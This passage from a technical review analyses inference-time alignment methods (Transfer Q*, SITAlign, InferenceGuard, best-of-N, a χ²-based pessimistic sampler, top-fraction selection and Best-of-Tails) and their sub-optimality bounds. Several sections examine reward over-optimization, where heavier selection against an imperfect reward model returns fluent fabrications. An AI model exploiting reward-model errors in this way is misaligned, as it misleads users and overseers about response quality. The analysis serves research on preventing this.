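In the proof, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities is a product. Tilting during fine-tuning contributes a factor of at most exp(r_max/β), and steering contributes a factor of at most exp(r_max/α) at each of the T positions. With β = 0.1, r_max = 1 and the paper's setting of α = 1, the bound is 138 nats for 128 tokens and 2,058 nats for 2,048 tokens, the longest continuation allowed in the experiments. The best-of-N formula gives only 3.86 nats for 128 candidates.

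With exact values, the growth with length is avoidable. The second step of the first proof already shows that α·h_α is at most r_max. Since h_α equals KL(π_dec ‖ π_aligned), steering adds no more than r_max/α nats in total, and

KL(π_dec ‖ π_ref) ≤ (1/β + 1/α) · r_max

at any length. For the settings above, this is 11 nats. The published bound does have one advantage: it requires only that every score lies between 0 and r_max, so it still holds when the scores are noisy. Each noisy score can push the text in an arbitrary direction, and those pushes can accumulate over a long response.

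### What the proof leaves out

The theorem assumes that Transfer Q* has access to the expected reward after every candidate token. The published algorithm instead generates one completion per candidate and uses that completion's score. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores sampling error. They describe the extension to finite samples as standard but do not carry it out.

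Estimating each token's value from a single completion can make steering lower the expected reward instead of raising it. Take tokens a and b again, but suppose that the starting model chooses a 90% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.48. Steering the choice with exact values at α = 0.1 raises this to 0.497 if the model then finishes unaided. With one completion per token, b's completion succeeds 30% of the time, and the sampler then usually picks b. Overall, it picks b about 28% of the time, and the expected reward falls to 0.443. Averaging more completions would reduce the error, but compute would grow in proportion to their number. A larger α also reduces the harm, but steers less.

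The algorithm also considers only ten candidate tokens at each position, so the second step compares steering against the fine-tuned model restricted to those ten tokens, which may do worse than the unrestricted model. The restriction invalidates the bound on distance as well. If the ten tokens hold 95% of the probability at every position, dropping the others can add about 0.05 nats per token to the distance, or about 105 nats over 2,048 tokens.

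The experiments probably don't meet the assumption that the model is exactly optimal. Three of the six direct-transfer setups pair one DPO model, Zephyr-7B-α, with three different reward models. That model could be optimal for all three only if their scores differed by just a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. The theorem also doesn't cover indirect transfer or errors in the reward.

### Thresholds on several rewards

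Sometimes a developer wants the most helpful response that is also acceptably harmless. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward while requiring each of the others to reach a threshold. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people often settle for options that are good enough. To motivate the thresholds, the paper reports that GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses harmless when they scored at least −12 on a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0.

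At each position, SITAlign seeks the next-token distribution that maximizes the average of Q₁, the value for the main reward, minus α times the KL divergence from the starting model. The average of every other value Qᵢ must be at least a threshold cᵢ. The standard approach gives each constraint a price λᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything in one function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[Q₁] − α·KL(π ‖ π_start) + Σ λᵢ·(E[Qᵢ] − cᵢ).

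For fixed prices, the best distribution is again a tilt:

π(z|s) ∝ π_start(z|s) · exp((Q₁(s,z) + Σ λᵢ·Qᵢ(s,z))/α).

SITAlign estimates the values with Transfer Q*. Finding the optimal Lagrange multipliers λ would require solving an optimization problem at every token, so the method uses a quadratic approximation around λ = 0 that has a closed-form solution, and sets negative multipliers to zero.

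This approximation can miss the threshold by a wide margin. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, both have a main value of 0, and their safety values are 1 and 0. The threshold is 0.9 and α = 1. For one constraint, the formula becomes λ = (c − E[Q])/E[Q²], with averages under the starting model. This gives λ = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, but the tilted distribution then has an average safety value of only 0.69. Meeting the threshold exactly requires λ = log 9 ≈ 2.2.

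*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* splits the gap in the Lagrangian into two parts, one for the policy and one for the prices. Let π* now be the best policy that meets the thresholds, λ* the correct prices and λ̂ the approximate ones. In the notation used for Transfer Q*, the bounds are

L(π*, λ*) − L(π_dec, λ*) ≤ β·KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − α·h_α,

L(π_dec, λ*) − L(π_dec, λ̂) ≤ Λ·(α·L_log·L_Z + c_max).

In the second line, Λ is the largest possible norm of the vector of Lagrange multipliers, L_log and L_Z limit how fast the logarithm and the normalizing sum can change, and c_max is the largest threshold.

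The first bound reuses the Transfer Q* proof, with the combined reward r₁ + Σ λᵢ*·rᵢ in place of a single reward. That proof assumes a starting model that is exactly optimal for the combined reward. SITAlign starts from a model tuned for the main reward alone and estimates each reward's value with a model tuned for that reward, so neither step of the proof applies directly.

The second bound does not depend on how accurate the approximate prices are, because the last step of its proof replaces the error in the prices with Λ. It can also be very loose. The experiments use a harmlessness threshold of −12, and the proof requires the threshold's absolute value, so the bound is at least 12Λ.

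Even a small gap in the Lagrangian would not guarantee that a response is acceptable. If a constraint's Lagrange multiplier is 2, a gain of 0.2 in the main value offsets falling 0.1 below the threshold. The constraints also apply only to averages over the next token, so some responses can fall far below the threshold if others lie above it.

The empirical results are more encouraging than the theory. With the threshold set so that responses won or tied on harmlessness in half the comparisons, SITAlign beat multi-objective decoding by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by GPT-4's win-or-tie rate. Multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness, a trade SITAlign is designed to make. These rates are averages, so they do not show how often individual responses broke the constraint.

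### A safety limit for every response

A policy can meet a limit on average safety cost and still produce rare but serious failures. If the limit is 10, for example, 90% of its responses could have a cost of 0 and the other 10% a cost of 100. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims for a stricter guarantee, that a response exceeds its budget with probability zero.

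The method tracks a remaining safety budget alongside the text. The budget starts at d, and each new token's safety cost reduces it. A discount factor can make later costs count for less. Because safety costs cannot be negative, a response that has used up its budget can never recover it. The method minimizes a task cost, the negative of the reward, and removes the constraint by setting this cost to infinity whenever the remaining budget reaches zero.

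The safety theorem then follows because a policy with any positive probability of exceeding the budget would have infinite expected cost. An optimal policy with finite expected cost therefore never exceeds the budget. Unlike the bounds for Transfer Q*, the theorem doesn't depend on the KL divergence from the reference model or on the length of the response.

The theorem assumes that some policy always stays within the budget and that the method finds an exact optimum. The result implies real safety only if the safety costs are correct. Ji and colleagues also assume that the language model's internal states contain all the information needed to determine the costs and the next state, so that a small network can learn values from those states. Because a program that writes text chooses every token itself, finding the exact optimum means finding the best response that fits the budget. The theorem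 guarantees that this response is within the budget, but not that a practical search will find it.

The practical version, InferenceGuard, searches over blocks of 32 tokens. A small network, trained on five sampled responses per prompt, predicts whether a partial response will stay within the budget and what its final task cost will be. If the network predicts a violation, the block receives a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one. The search keeps the best quarter of its candidates. If it finds no safe candidate, it samples once more while avoiding the tokens it has just tried. It then continues even if every candidate looks unsafe, so it can return a response that exceeds the budget.

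Ji and colleagues tested it with a budget of 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts for measuring safety. On Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, 100% of responses stayed within the budget, compared with 91.04% on Alpaca-7B, which had no such training. The 100% result is weaker evidence than the theorem's guarantee, because even if it covers all 3,400 test prompts, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.09%, at 95% confidence.

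Their comparison also supports the distinction between limiting the average safety cost and limiting the cost of each response. They added a fixed penalty for safety costs, as in a Lagrangian, to best-of-N, beam search and ARGS. Some versions had a reasonable average cost, but all of them produced responses over the budget. ARGS tended to stay safe by giving very short answers, which earned poor rewards. Best-of-N and beam search came closer to InferenceGuard when they tracked the remaining budget. Tracking did not help ARGS, because it commits to one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens once the budget is used up.

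A developer could enforce the limit more simply by scoring each finished response and replacing any that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal. This works without an exact optimum, as long as the refusal is within the budget. InferenceGuard could then make refusals less frequent. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work. They measured safety with the same cost model that guided the search, and a harmful response to which this model assigns a low cost would pass both the search and the final check.

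## Sub-optimality bounds with an imperfect reward model

When the reward model can be wrong, extra computation may widen the sub-optimality gap. Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on this gap for any method, given the accuracy of the reward model and the reference model's chance of writing good responses. They show that the gap for best-of-N can exceed this bound and propose a method that achieves it.

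### Reward error and coverage

In this framework, an algorithm receives a prompt and draws N responses from the reference model. It has access to each response's reward-model score r and its probability under the reference model, but not to the true reward r*. Both rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and N measures the compute. Best-of-N, soft best-of-N and rejection sampling all work this way.

The accuracy of the reward model is its mean squared error on the reference model's own text:

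ε² = E[(r(x,y) − r*(x,y))²], averaging over y drawn from π_ref.

The coverage coefficient describes how well the reference model covers a comparator π*:

C = E[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], averaging over y drawn from π*.

A larger coefficient C means worse coverage. If the comparator is identical to the reference model, C = 1. If it is the reference model restricted to its best responses, and the reference model gives those responses a total probability of 1/16, C = 16.

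One inequality connects the two quantities. The average error of the reward model under any policy π equals the average, under the reference model, of the error times the ratio π/π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the root mean squares of the two factors. For the error, the root mean square is ε. For the ratio, it is the square root of π's own coverage coefficient, C(π). Therefore

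|E_π[r − r*]| ≤ √(C(π)·ε²).

With ε = 0.01, the reward model can misjudge a policy with a coefficient of 16 by at most 0.04. With a coefficient of 10,000, the limit rises to 1, which is the whole range of rewards when R_max = 1. So a reward model that is accurate on ordinary text can be badly wrong about a policy whose outputs are very different from that text.

### A limit for every algorithm

Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm in this framework can do better than this inequality suggests, apart from a constant factor. For any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there are a true reward, a reward model with error ε and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C for which

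gap ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²).

A simple example shows where such a limit comes from. The reference model's responses fall into 16 equally likely groups, and the reward model scores every response 0.5. The true reward is also 0.5, except in one group, where it is 0.54. The mean squared error is 0.04²/16 = 0.0001, so ε = 0.01. The comparator writes only responses from the better group, which gives C = 16. The scores are the same whichever group is better, so an algorithm's output distribution is too. That distribution must give at least one group a probability of 1/16 or less. If that group is the better one, the algorithm loses at least 0.04 · 15/16 ≈ 0.038. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.01 for these values.

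Drawing more responses would not help. The user needs a more accurate reward model, a reference model that writes good responses more often, or a less demanding comparator. But the theorem describes a worst case, and another reward model with the same ε might make mistakes only among poor responses, where they do no harm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward error, so their bounds may be conservative.

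### How best-of-N loses reward

Best-of-N can get less reward than the comparator because none of its N draws is as good as the comparator's response, or because it picks a response that the reward model scores too highly.

We can bound the loss from missing good responses by considering a hypothetical sampler that receives the same N draws and can also compute the comparator's probabilities. It accepts a draw y with probability π*(y|x)/(M·π_ref(y|x)), or with probability 1 if this exceeds 1. If the ratio π*/π_ref never exceeds M, accepted draws follow the comparator exactly. Otherwise the sampler produces some of the comparator's responses too rarely. By Markov's inequality, the comparator puts at most C/M of its probability on those responses, so the resulting loss is at most R_max·C/M.

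The probability that the imaginary sampler accepts none of the draws is about exp(−N/M). Setting M = N/log(R_max/ε) reduces this probability to about ε/R_max and makes the other loss R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/N. Best-of-N returns the top-scoring draw, so its expected reward-model score is at least as high as the imaginary sampler's.

The loss from over-optimization follows from the earlier inequality. Best-of-N can only return a response it has drawn, so the probability that it returns a given response y is at most N times the reference probability of y. The coverage coefficient of Best-of-N's own policy is therefore at most N, and the reward model can overrate its output by up to √(N·ε²).

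Together, these steps give the theorem of Huang and colleagues. Up to a constant factor, and for N of at least about C·log(R_max/ε),

gap ≤ R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

KL divergence makes best-of-N look safer than the coverage coefficient does. Best-of-400 is only about 5 nats from the reference model by the usual formula, but with continuous scores its coverage coefficient is N²/(2N − 1) ≈ 200. Squared reward errors can therefore matter a great deal even when the KL divergence looks small.

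As N rises, the loss from missing good responses shrinks and the loss from over-optimization grows. They are equal when

N = (R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3),

and each is then (R_max·C·ε²·log(R_max/ε))^(1/3). Apart from the logarithm, the bound for a well-chosen N falls as ε^(2/3), whereas the limit for all algorithms falls as ε. Making the reward model 1,000 times more accurate would reduce the best-of-N bound only about 100-fold.

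With C = 16, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the balance is at N ≈ 379, where each loss is about 0.19. The limit's expression √(C·ε²) is 0.04. The next table ignores constant factors and also shows a more favourable case, in which π*/π_ref never exceeds 16:

| N | Missing good responses, C = 16 | Missing good responses, ratio never above 16 | Over-optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
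| 379 | 0.19 | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | below 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 1.00 |

The over-optimization loss in the bound can actually occur. Suppose one response in 400 is a fabrication with a true reward of 0.3, but the reward model scores it just above 0.5. All other responses have a score and a true reward of 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.2²/400 = 0.0001, so ε is again 0.01. Best-of-400 draws at least one fabrication 63% of the time and then returns a fabrication, which lowers the expected true reward by about 0.13. A single draw from the reference model loses only 0.0005 in expectation. Huang and colleagues prove that losses of order √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors, can occur at every sufficiently large N, even when the comparator is well covered. This matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

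They also prove that for any N, there is a problem with a well-covered comparator on which best-of-N has a gap of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The slower rate is therefore a property of best-of-N itself. N controls both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model, so the user cannot increase one without the other.

### When best-of-N reaches the better rate

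The table's favourable case uses a stricter measure of coverage, C_∞, which is the largest value of π*/π_ref for any response. C is an average, so it can be small even when some ratios are large. Suppose a comparator places a tenth of its probability on responses that the reference model writes once in a thousand attempts. The ratio for these responses is 100, but they add only 0.1 · 100 = 10 to C.

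If C_∞ is small, the imaginary sampler can set M = C_∞ and reproduce the comparator without missing anything. All that remains of the loss from missing good responses is the chance of accepting no draw, which falls as exp(−N/C_∞). N therefore needs to exceed C_∞ by only a logarithmic factor, and the gap is at most about

√(C_∞·ε²·log(R_max/ε)).

This restores the rate ε, apart from the logarithm. For C_∞ = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.09 at N = 74. Raising N further still increases over-optimization, so the user must choose N well.

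Huang and colleagues expect C_∞ to be much larger than C in general. Policies formed by exponential weighting can have a small C but an exponentially large C_∞. An important exception is a task where answers are only right or wrong. The best comparator for such a task is the reference model restricted to right answers. If the reference model gives right answers a total probability of p, the ratio of the comparator's probability to the reference model's is 1/p for each right answer, so C and C_∞ are equal.

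### Penalizing poor coverage

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, uses one parameter for the number of draws and another for caution. It replaces the KL penalty with the χ² divergence, which in their definition is half of C(π) − 1. Its target is the policy that maximizes

E_π[r] − β·(C(π) − 1)/2.

This choice follows from the possible error √(C(π)·ε²). For any β above zero, that error is at most β·C(π)/2 + ε²/(2β), so

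E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − β·C(π)/2 − ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side differs from the objective only by a constant. The method therefore chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward, which is why Huang and colleagues call it pessimistic.

A bound on the gap follows quickly. The chosen policy has at least as high a guarantee as the comparator, and the reward model underrates the comparator by at most √(C·ε²). The exact target distribution therefore satisfies

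gap ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C makes this bound 2·√(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound for all algorithms up to a constant factor. In the numerical example, β is 0.0025 and the gap is at most 0.08.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to 1, gives the target distribution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − λ)/β).

The threshold λ makes the total probability 1. The weight rises linearly with the score, instead of exponentially as in the tilted distribution, and responses that score below λ receive none. The four responses from the opening section, with D as the fluent fabrication, show the effect of β:

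| β | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, the pessimistic method achieves a true reward of about 0.53 at the best β, compared with at most 0.45 for the tilted distribution and at most about 0.50 for best-of-N. But with a very small β, the pessimistic method always returns the fabrication. The theorem guarantees little with a reward model this poor, because ε is about 0.22 and the comparator that always writes response C has a coefficient of 6.7, which makes the bound on the gap greater than 1.

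### Sampling from the pessimistic distribution

The published algorithm approximates the target distribution in four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over these responses is 1. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Draw new responses, up to N of them. Accept each with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R_max − λ), and return the first one accepted.
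4. If the algorithm accepts none, return one more draw from the reference model.

In the example at β = 0.25, the exact threshold is 0.14 and R_max is 1. Step 3 then always rejects response A, accepts B with probability 0.42 and C with probability 0.77, and always accepts D. It needs 3.4 draws on average.

Linear weights also greatly reduce the worst-case number of draws in rejection sampling. With the exact threshold, the expected number is at most R_max/β + 1, compared with up to exp(R_max/β) for the tilted distribution. At β = 0.05 and R_max = 1, these bounds are 21 and about 485 million. Huang and colleagues add that the tilted distribution can fail to achieve the optimal guarantee whatever value of β the user chooses for it.

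The full guarantee, including sampling error, has the same three terms up to a constant factor. It holds once N exceeds a constant times (R_max/β)·log(R_max/(β·ε)) and continues to hold as N grows. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. The theorem is slightly weaker than the name suggests, because true reward may still fall with N if the method starts out better than its guarantee, though not below the guaranteed level.

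This robustness requires more compute. In the numerical example, the required N is about 4,200 when the unknown constant is ignored, compared with 379 for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues describe the compute requirement as only slightly larger because they compare the exponents of 1/ε, which are 1 and 2/3. They also show that any algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε draws to reach the optimal rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

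The method still depends on a good choice of β. In the example, making β ten times too large or too small worsens the guarantee for the exact distribution from 0.08 to 0.24. The ideal value depends on C and ε, which users normally don't know. The advantage over best-of-N is that a suitable β exists and doesn't have to be chosen again when compute is added.

### Experiments with the pessimistic method

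Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems in MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They generated 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with the reported margins of error. Best-of-N used N = 8,192, and the pessimistic method could draw at most that many responses.

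| Benchmark and method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ARMO-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
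| MATH, pessimistic | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

On GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy below the reference model's, while the pessimistic method left it about unchanged. With ARMO-RM, the strongest on that benchmark, best-of-N did slightly better than the pessimistic method. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error overlap in all but one, GSM8K with OASST.

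The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the table reports its best β but a fixed N for best-of-N. The table therefore shows that the method protects against drawing too many responses, but not that it beats best-of-N with a well-tuned N. Sriraman and Block read the experiments as showing that tuned best-of-N mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Adam Block co-wrote both papers.

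Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because every task has only right and wrong answers. C and C_∞ are then equal for the best comparator, so their theorem predicts nearly optimal results for tuned best-of-N. They expect a clearer difference where quality has finer gradations, such as the correctness of a whole proof. This explanation doesn't fully account for the good results at an untuned N of 8,192. At that N, the over-optimization term is about 90·ε, which exceeds the whole reward range of 1 unless ε is below 0.011. The stronger reward models may be that accurate, but it seems more likely that their errors do less harm than in the worst case.

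The later paper *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) provides a partial check of these results. It adds random noise to the scores in best-of-N and the pessimistic method, to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model. It also tests both methods without noise on Phi-3-Mini, with 4,096 candidates. On GSM8K with OASST, best-of-N without noise changed accuracy by −5.18 ± 1.23% and the pessimistic method by 0.85 ± 0.90%. Both figures are close to the original results.

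The MMLU results with Llama-RM did not agree with the original experiments, in which both methods gained about 25%. Jain and colleagues report −12.74 ± 2.92% for best-of-N and 4.69 ± 2.40% for the pessimistic method. The difference in N seems unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 40 points for best-of-N. The protection with the weakest reward model on GSM8K is therefore better supported than the size of the other differences.

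### The case for judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block argue that both measures in this framework, mean squared error and expected true reward, fit common practice poorly. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and best-of-N uses only the order of their scores. Doubling every score preserves that order but can greatly increase the mean squared error.

This analysis replaces mean squared error with the pairwise error ε_pw, the average error over pairs of responses drawn from the reference model. A pair has error 1 if the reward model and the true reward rank the two responses in opposite orders, ½ if only one of the two rewards gives a tie, and 0 otherwise. The analysis also measures the gap in win rate against the reference model instead of in expected reward.

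For coverage, they measure how much of the comparator's probability lies above M times the reference probability:

E_M = Σ max(0, π*(y|x) − M·π_ref(y|x)), summed over all responses.

This excess is zero if the ratio never exceeds M. Their bound for best-of-N is then, up to a constant factor,

win-rate gap ≤ N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

The over-optimization term bounds the loss from disagreements between the two rewards. Best-of-N raises the probability of any response at most N-fold, so these disagreements become at most N times as frequent, and each causes at most one lost comparison. The excess E_M again accounts for good responses that the draws miss.

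Sriraman and Block also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below a constant times the minimum of M·ε_pw + E_M over M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal by this measure, since it matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor. If we know only the comparator's coverage coefficient C, we can still bound E_M by C/(4M), and the best N then gives a rate of about √(C·ε_pw).

### Choosing from a top fraction

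A large N still causes reward hacking under win rate. In the example with one fabrication in 400, ε_pw is only about 0.005, but best-of-400 has a win rate of about 18% against the reference model. Best-of-10 keeps a win rate of 49%. Sriraman and Block prevent this decline with a variant that maximizes

E_π[r] − R_max·E_M(π),

where E_M(π) is the same excess for the policy π being chosen. Raising a response's probability is free until it reaches M times its reference probability. Beyond that point, each unit of probability costs R_max, which no gain in score can exceed. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring responses M times their reference probability until the total reaches 1. This is the reference model restricted to the top 1/M of its responses.

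In practice the method draws N responses and picks one at random from the best N/M, rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it chooses among the top 50. If N is no larger than M, it is ordinary best-of-N. It does not need to estimate a threshold for the scores or run a rejection sampler. Up to a constant factor, its win-rate gap is at most

E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N,

where E_M is again the comparator's excess. More draws now only reduce the bound. In the fabrication example with M = 10, the win rate stays at about 49% however large N becomes, because fabrications make up only 2.5% of the top tenth.

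M still needs tuning. With M = 400, the top fraction would contain only fabrications. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when users don't need protection against a large N.

They also prove that the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse by win rate. For any factor, there is a problem in which the χ² method's gap at the best β is at least that many times the top-fraction method's gap at the best M. The χ² weights depend on the size of the scores, while the top-fraction method and the win rate depend only on their order.

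These results also extend to other opponents, such as a strong commercial model, if the opponent never assigns a response more than L times the probability that the reference model does. The over-optimization term then grows L-fold. For long responses from a very different model, L could be so large that the bound is vacuous.

### Why the two results are compatible

The claims that best-of-N is suboptimal and that it is optimal concern different assumptions and different goals. Suppose the reward model is perfect, and the reference model writes a response with reward 1 once in 1,000 attempts. All its other responses have rewards spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.5. The comparator always writes a response with reward 1:

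| | Comparator | Best-of-100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Win rate against the reference model | 99.95% | about 99% | about 1 point |

Best-of-100 finds an outstanding response less than 10% of the time, and missing it lowers the expected reward a lot but the win rate very little. According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier lower bounds for expected reward similarly rely on rare responses that greatly affect the average reward but barely affect the win rate.

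Either measure of error can also be small while the other is large. If the reward model doubles every true reward, the pairwise error is zero but the squared error may be large. Tiny random errors among responses with nearly equal true rewards give a small squared error but can reverse many comparisons. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small gap in expected reward, so their theorem cannot replace the earlier one. When rewards are only 0 or 1, expected reward and win rate agree up to a constant factor, and tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal under both analyses.

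The choice therefore depends on what users lose when a response is bad. Win rate is the natural measure if a chatbot's owner cares only about how often people prefer its answers. It is less suitable when some failures are much worse than others, because dangerous medical advice and a slightly dull answer each count as one lost comparison. Sriraman and Block report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show how the top-fraction method performs with real reward models.

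### Adjusting caution to each prompt

The methods described so far apply the same level of caution to every prompt. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in the same month, adjusts it according to how the scores are distributed near their maximum. It first scales scores to between 0 and 1, then assumes that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ).

About 56% of responses score above 0.9 when κ = 4, compared with one in 10,000 when κ = 0.25. Hsu and colleagues call the distribution heavy-tailed when κ is large and light-tailed when it is small, so "heavy" here means that many responses score near the maximum.

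Their analysis isolates the parts of an upper bound on the gap that depend on the selection rule: sampling error, plus possible reward error, minus the gain in reward-model score. They compare exponential weights, as in soft best-of-N, with linear weights:

- When many responses score near the maximum, there is little to gain from separating them, and strong exponential weights greatly increase the possible reward error. Linear weights are safer.
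- When high scores are rare, linear weights hardly favour the few promising responses. Exponential weights achieve a larger gain in score.

Best-of-Tails moves between the two with a parameter α from 1 to 2:

weight = (1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Here λ is a fixed temperature, unrelated to the threshold in the χ² method. The weight approaches exp(r/λ) as α approaches 1, and equals 1 + r/λ at α = 2. At λ = 0.1, the exponential weight favours a response with a score of 1 over one with a score of 0.5 by 148 to 1, and the linear weight by only 1.8 to 1. Most of the change happens close to α = 1, with odds of 18 to 1 at α = 1.1 and 2.9 to 1 at α = 1.5.

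To estimate κ, the method uses the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values. It sorts the N scores from highest to lowest and averages over the top K, where K is about √N:

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log((1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i))), for i from 1 to K.

The method then sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀). Suppose the four highest scores among 16 responses are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90, and the fifth is 0.80. Then κ̂ is about 1.4, and with κ₀ = 0.1, the value used in one of the experiments, α is 1.93. If the top four were 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.81 instead, κ̂ would be 0.14 and α would be 1.58. Finally, the method draws one of the candidates with probability proportional to its weight.

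Hsu and colleagues tested three reference models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, using four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than the pessimistic method.

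It outperformed all the alternatives with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, but only matched best-of-N with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU. With Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K, it ended up close to the pessimistic method. The overall pattern was similar on AlpacaFarm, although there another reward model stood in for the true reward.

The pessimistic baseline in these comparisons is weaker than the method of Huang and colleagues because it uses the weight 1 + r/λ without the threshold that removes low-scoring responses. However small λ is, the ratio of two responses' weights never exceeds the ratio of their scores, so a response that scores 1 gets at most twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. The original method can concentrate on the best responses if β is small. The early levelling-off therefore doesn't show that χ² regularization itself is too cautious.

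Best-of-Tails also has no direct evidence about whether high scores are correct. The Hill estimator cannot distinguish a rare fabrication that scores very close to the maximum from a rare excellent response with the same score. Either one raises κ̂ and makes the method more cautious, even though caution helps only against the fabrication. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and misleading when the scores form several clusters. Their heuristic formula for α adjusts it in the direction their theory suggests but is not optimal for every prompt, and users must still choose κ₀, K and λ.

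## What it takes to apply a bound, and whether theory favours decoding or training

Best-of-Tails sets its level of caution using the scores of the sampled responses, which any user can observe. The bounds depend on coverage, reward error, the range of the rewards, and constants that the theorems leave unspecified, all of which are harder to obtain.

### Measuring coverage

When answers are either right or wrong, a user with an answer checker can measure coverage directly. The comparator that produces only right answers has a coverage coefficient of C = 1/p, where p is the reference model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers are right, p is about 2% and C is about 50. If none are right, the user knows with 95% confidence only that p is below 0.3%, so C is above about 330.

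Researchers usually report averages over many prompts instead. A repeated-sampling curve shows the share of prompts on which at least one of k draws is right, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. Huang and colleagues cite such experiments as evidence that existing models cover good responses well on standard tasks. But the same point on the curve can come from very different spreads of p across prompts. Suppose one model has p = 25% on every prompt, while another has 50% on half of them and 0.1% on the rest. Both solve about 25% of prompts with one draw. With 100 draws, the first solves nearly all of them and the second about 55%. The average C is 4 for the first and about 500 for the second.

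The curves also count lucky guesses. Random guessing on a four-option question gets at least one right answer in 16 draws 99% of the time. The curves also assume a checker that recognizes the right answer, whereas best-of-N has to pick it using the reward model.

Open-ended writing has no obvious set of right answers, so the user must first choose a comparator, such as a fine-tuned model. If both models' probabilities are available, C is the average of π*/π_ref over the fine-tuned model's responses, but a few responses with huge ratios can dominate this average. The KL divergence is easier to estimate and gives a lower limit, C ≥ exp(KL), because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, C is therefore at least 22,000, and the guarantee √(C·ε²) is at least 148·ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is informative only if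 ε is below 0.007.

### Measuring reward error

To measure ε, the user needs true rewards for the reference model's responses. A checker can supply them for mathematics. For human preferences, Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists, since people only reveal which of two responses they prefer. Their pairwise error avoids this problem.

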